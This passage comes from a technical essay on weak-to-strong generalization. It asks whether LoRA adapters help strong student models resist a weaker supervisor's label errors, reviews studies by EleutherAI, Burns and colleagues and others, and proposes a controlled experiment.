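A perfect copy of the supervisor has k = 0 and l = 1, which gives 85%. A student that never moves from the base model has k = 1 and l = 0, which gives 80%. The student beats its supervisor only if

k > 1.5 × (1 − l)

With k = 0.6 and l = 0.8, the student's accuracy is 88%. A stronger anchor might raise k to 0.8 but lower l to 0.5. The student would then keep more of what the base model knew, but its accuracy would drop to 85.5%. In general, the anchor helps only if it preserves more of the base model's right answers than it blocks of the supervisor's. This is harder when the base model knows less about the task.

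An adapter cannot selectively preserve a model's true beliefs. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that unwanted associations already in a model's weights can persist through LoRA training on clean data, partly because the adapter's changes are small compared with the pretrained weights.

The forgetting experiments can't measure k because they train on data that researchers treat as correct, which leaves almost no examples where the base model is right and the training label is wrong. The result that LoRA forgets less on other tasks might carry over to k, because a small update leaves most behavior unchanged both on and off the training task. But the training loss pushes directly against the base model's answer on a mislabeled email, whereas nothing in the loss pushes the model to get everyday scenes wrong.

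To measure k and l, researchers would need test questions with known answers, along with the base model's and the supervisor's answers to them. They could then sort the questions into the four rows and count how many answers in each row the student had kept or learned at several points in training. Öncel's counts of changed answers come close to this and show why averages aren't enough. On true/false questions about older events, Llama-3.1-8B changed 8.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

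A fair test of LoRA would compare it with full fine-tuning at the same l, with several learning rates for each. Otherwise the test would repeat the problem that Liu and colleagues found, and the adapter would seem to keep right answers when it had only learned less. The test should also include supervisors with systematic errors, like the length and negation supervisors, because k may be high for random errors and low for systematic ones.

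How researchers test the base model also matters, because a model that has learned a lot about spam may still answer badly when the question comes in an unfamiliar form. Researchers could put a few solved examples in the prompt, or train a linear classifier with correct labels on the model's frozen internal features. Training a second classifier on the student's features would show whether the knowledge is still there when the student's answers copy the supervisor's. If it is, a developer might still be able to draw it out.

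Without correct answers, a developer can measure only how much the student has changed. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* measures forgetting as the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the base model's. This measure needs no labels, so it would work on the emails, but it counts both corrected mistakes and lost correct answers as forgetting.

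## Weak-to-strong experiments that use adapters

Several research groups have used LoRA adapters to train strong students on a weaker model's labels, which is the situation the anchoring argument describes. Most trained every student the same way. Testing whether the adapter helps also requires a student trained on the same labels without an adapter or at a different rank. Only Burns and colleagues seem to have tried this.

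### A rank-8 student that beats its supervisor

In 2024, EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has a sixteenth as many weights. The supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling trained for three epochs with rank-8 adapters. The team stopped the student's training early, when it best predicted held-out weak labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive, meaning the student outperformed its supervisor, on all 21 datasets that left room for a difference between the models.

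A student with an adapter can beat its supervisor, but EleutherAI didn't train a student with full fine-tuning for comparison, so its results don't show whether the adapter was the reason. Burns and colleagues' fully fine-tuned students also beat their supervisors in almost every setting. EleutherAI also guarded against copying by stopping training early and normally using the loss term that rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions. The student's learning rate was 0.00008, about a sixth of the supervisor's, and this slower learning may have helped as well.

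The team then tried to get more out of the student:

- It let the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, then did this once more. The copies weren't consistently better.
- It compared the confidence term with the ordinary loss. The confidence term did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. With a coin toss for each dataset, 16 or more wins would happen only 1.3% of the time, so the term's few losses must have been larger than its typical gains.
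- It trained simple classifiers on Llama's frozen internal features, using the weak labels. It then used their predictions as final answers, as replacement labels, or to find and drop the 10% of labels they disagreed with most. All three did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Alternatively, the adapter and early stopping may have already done what the additional methods were meant to do. Testing a fully fine-tuned student would have helped distinguish these explanations.

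The two models may also have been too close in size for an adapter to matter much. If pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of weights, as EleutherAI assumes, the larger model used about 256 times as much as the smaller one. Pretraining compute in the GPT-4 family varies by a factor of ten million, and Burns and colleagues saw students pick up their supervisors' errors late in training mainly when the gap was large.

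### What Burns and colleagues tried

Burns and colleagues cover LoRA in two sentences of an appendix on methods that mostly failed to help. They describe it as another way to regularize the student and report no improvement, even when they varied the rank. They don't give the ranks, tasks, learning rates or scores, and they warn that they didn't tune each method optimally.

| Method | What it is meant to do | Result |
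|---|---|---|
| LoRA at several ranks | Limit the directions of the update | No improvement |
| Stronger weight decay or dropout | Keep the student from fitting the weak labels too closely | No significant improvement |
| Training a linear output layer first, then all layers | Protect the pretrained features from damage early in training | No improvement |
| A moving average of the weights during training | Smooth out the changes | No improvement |
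| Training only a linear output layer | Leave the pretrained model unchanged | Similar trends, lower accuracy |

The failure of weight decay isn't strong evidence against anchoring, because in full fine-tuning, ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, not toward its pretrained value. The list includes no penalty on the student's distance from the base model, in either its weights or its answers.

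The LoRA result is more direct evidence against the anchoring argument, because the students had room to improve. On the language datasets, stopping training at a better point could alone have added 10 points of PGR. If a rank limit could capture most of that gain, a sweep over ranks would probably have shown some improvement even without careful tuning, but a gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

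In a footnote, Burns and colleagues add that their students tended to be bad at imitating their supervisors, so regularization could matter more for students that fit weak labels well. That may be true, but the students that imitate best are also the most likely to learn the patterns in their supervisors' errors, and a low rank does little to prevent this.

Another of their experiments bears on whether pretrained knowledge needs protection at all. They trained linear classifiers with correct labels on the model's final internal features to measure how easily the right answers can be read from them. On a subset of the language tasks, classifiers on the base model's features averaged 72% accuracy. New classifiers trained after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels reached 78%, and full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. So even an unrestricted update on flawed labels made the right answers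 easier to read from the features. The new classifiers were also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained students themselves, so some of the students' errors came from how they turned their features into answers.

### Studies that use LoRA for convenience

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used LoRA for all its fine-tuning because of a limited budget. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead fully fine-tuned a Qwen-7B student for one epoch on labels from each of 28 small models. Comparing results between such papers can't isolate the effect of an adapter, because the supervisors, datasets and learning rates also differ.

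Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report enough results in *Trust Functions* to show how much wrong labels hurt a LoRA student. They used the smallest model in each of two families to label multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. Unlike the supervisors of Burns and colleagues, these had no fine-tuning on correct labels, and their accuracy averaged only 43.1% (OLMo2) and 52.6% (Qwen3) on the five test sets. The table shows the students' average accuracy on the same tests. The PGR values are calculated from these scores.

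| Student | Before training | LoRA on weak labels | LoRA on correct labels | PGR before training | PGR after weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The performance gap recovered (PGR) for OLMo2-13B was 0.81 before it was trained on any labels, because it already performed far better than its supervisor. Training on the weak labels raised its PGR by only 0.02. Because a high PGR can reflect the student's ability before training, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's starting score. By that measure, training on weak labels produced 12% of the improvement that correct labels did for OLMo2-13B, and 87% for Qwen3-14B.

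Wrong labels lowered OLMo2-13B's score by 6.5 points compared with correct ones, but lowered Qwen3-14B's by only 1.0. Both students used LoRA, so an adapter alone doesn't determine how much a student resists its supervisor's errors. The team also trained a small network to judge from the supervisor's internal activity which weak labels were likely to be right. The adapter alone had left most of the loss from wrong labels in place, but when OLMo2-13B was trained only on the labels this network rated most likely to be right, it reached 80.9%, almost as high as with correct labels. Some of this gain may come from easier questions, since a supervisor is more often right about those.

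The work of Feng and colleagues on hidden preferences comes closest to a controlled comparison, although it had no weak supervisor. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, student networks learned to classify handwritten digits by copying a teacher network on images of random noise, without ever seeing a digit. Accuracy rose with the adapter's rank, up to a rank of about 16. When the researchers restricted the teacher's update to rank 1, low-rank students did equally well, high-rank students did worse, and fully fine-tuned students did worst.

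The researchers speculate that learning to classify ten digits takes an update of rank ten or more, while learning a favorite animal takes a much simpler one. That would be a problem for anchoring, because a low-rank student might learn its supervisor's simple bias but not a complicated skill.

No published study seems to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, or one rank with another, in weak-to-strong training and report the scores.

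### Which ceiling to use

PGR also depends on how researchers train the strong ceiling. The following scores are invented:

- weak supervisor: 0.70
- strong ceiling with full fine-tuning: 0.90
- strong ceiling with an adapter: 0.86
- student with an adapter: 0.80
- student with full fine-tuning: 0.81

The adapter student's PGR is 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 against the fully fine-tuned ceiling and 0.10/0.16 ≈ 0.63 against the adapter ceiling. The fully fine-tuned student's PGR is 0.11/0.20 = 0.55. When each student is compared with a ceiling trained by its own method, the adapter student appears better, at 0.63 to 0.55, although it is less accurate. LoRA's score is higher here partly because LoRA learns less from correct labels, which lowers its ceiling.

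The gap between the ceilings for limited updates and full fine-tuning can be large. When Burns and colleagues trained only a linear output layer on correct labels, they got 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. The gap is usually smaller for LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison on more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, an older Google language model. Thinking Machines found no gap on instruction and reasoning data as long as the adapter had enough capacity. The gap is likely to be largest at the lowest ranks, where the benefit should also be greatest according to the anchoring argument.

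Researchers sometimes have good reason to retrain the ceiling. Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modeling students additional pretraining on chat conversations without ratings. Because this also helped models trained on correct ratings, they gave the ceiling the same pretraining, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points. The extra pretraining made the test harder by raising the ceiling, whereas retraining the ceiling with LoRA can make the test easier.

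EleutherAI used a rank-8 model as its ceiling, so its PGR values may be too high or about right, depending on what full fine-tuning would have scored. A comparison of training methods should use the same ceiling for all of them, the best score any of them reaches when trained on correct labels. It should also report the accuracies. A ceiling trained with the student's own method is useful for the narrower question of how much the wrong labels lower the accuracy of a student trained that way.

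### An experiment that would isolate the adapter

Researchers could start with a task for which they know the right answers and have a real small model label 20,000 training questions. If it gets 2,000 wrong, they would then make two more sets of labels for the same questions, also with 2,000 errors each, one with errors on random questions and the other with errors on the longest questions. Burns and colleagues built label sets like these but don't report combining them with LoRA. Training on a fourth set, with no errors, would give the ceilings for the strong model's accuracy.

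The researchers would train the same strong model on each of the four sets at ranks 1, 8, 64 and 512 and with full fine-tuning. Every student would get the same number of labels, because *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a shortage of labels can filter out a supervisor's errors even without any other restriction. Five learning rates per method and three repeats would bring the total to 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 training runs.

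Researchers would choose each method's learning rate and stopping point only by agreement with held-out weak labels, since a developer facing the real problem would have no correct ones. This can favor students that copy their supervisor's errors. Li and Cai prove that more unlabeled data can't solve this problem. In one of their examples, the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's if one function is the truth and 3 lower if another is, but a developer without correct labels would observe the same thing in both cases. The researchers should therefore also report each method's best score when tuned on correct labels. If LoRA scores best only when they tune on weak labels, it helps because it is less sensitive to a bad stopping point.

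The true answers would be used only for scoring, on questions that played no part in tuning. Three measurements matter for every student:

1. **Accuracy on the true answers.** This decides whether the method works.
2. **The share of wrong training labels that the student reproduces.** This measures memorization and copied patterns together.
3. **Agreement with the supervisor's errors on new questions.** This shows which patterns the student has learned to repeat. Some questions are hard for every model, so researchers should subtract the rate at which the strong ceiling gives the same wrong answers. For the random supervisor this measurement should show nothing.

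The last part of the design is to compare students that fit the weak labels equally well, since LoRA may reproduce fewer wrong labels only because it has learned less of everything, as happened in several of the label-noise experiments. Shuttleworth and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at similar accuracy. Here, researchers could save checkpoints throughout training and pick the one from each method that reproduces, say, 92% of the 20,000 weak labels. The invented numbers below show what a benefit from LoRA would look like.

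| Student | Correct labels reproduced (of 18,000) | Wrong labels reproduced (of 2,000) | Total | Right answers on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 17,800 | 600 | 18,400 | 19,200 |
| Full fine-tuning | 17,200 | 1,200 | 18,400 | 18,000 |

Both students reject 1,600 labels, so their misfit is the same. On yes/no questions, rejecting a wrong label means giving the right answer. The LoRA student rejects 1,400 wrong labels and 200 correct ones, while the fully fine-tuned student rejects 800 of each. That would be evidence that the adapter makes the student reject wrong labels in particular. If both students had the same split, LoRA would have been learning the same things as full fine-tuning, more slowly.

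Each premise of the anchoring argument predicts a different result.

| Premise | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An adapter does not memorize isolated errors | With random errors, LoRA reproduces fewer wrong labels than full fine-tuning at equal fit | The difference disappears at equal fit |
| 2. The supervisor's errors are mostly isolated | Students of the real small model rarely repeat its errors on new questions, beyond those the ceiling also makes | They repeat them almost as often as students of the length supervisor do |
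| 3. The adapter fails to fit error, not truth | Most rejected labels are wrong, and the adapter's ceiling is as high as the full one | Many rejected labels are correct, or the adapter's ceiling is lower |
| 4. Pretrained knowledge survives | Where the base model was right and the supervisor wrong, LoRA keeps more right answers while learning as much from the supervisor's correct labels | LoRA keeps more only by learning less |

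Researchers should test premise 2 with fully fine-tuned students as well. If a LoRA student seldom repeats its supervisor's errors, the cause could be the adapter rather than a lack of patterns in the errors.

Even if all four results favored LoRA, developers would still need the LoRA student to be more accurate than the fully fine-tuned one, with both tuned on weak labels. If it were, the sweep could also help explain why. If the rank limit is responsible, the advantage should depend on rank even when each rank uses its own best learning rate. If slow learning is responsible, full fine-tuning at a low learning rate should do about as well as LoRA.

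Three repeats are enough to pick settings but not to detect a small benefit. If accuracy varies between repeats with a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 16 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level. They should also repeat the comparison on many datasets and decide in advance how large a difference would matter, because EleutherAI's results for the confidence term varied so much between datasets that 16 wins out of 21 were inconclusive.
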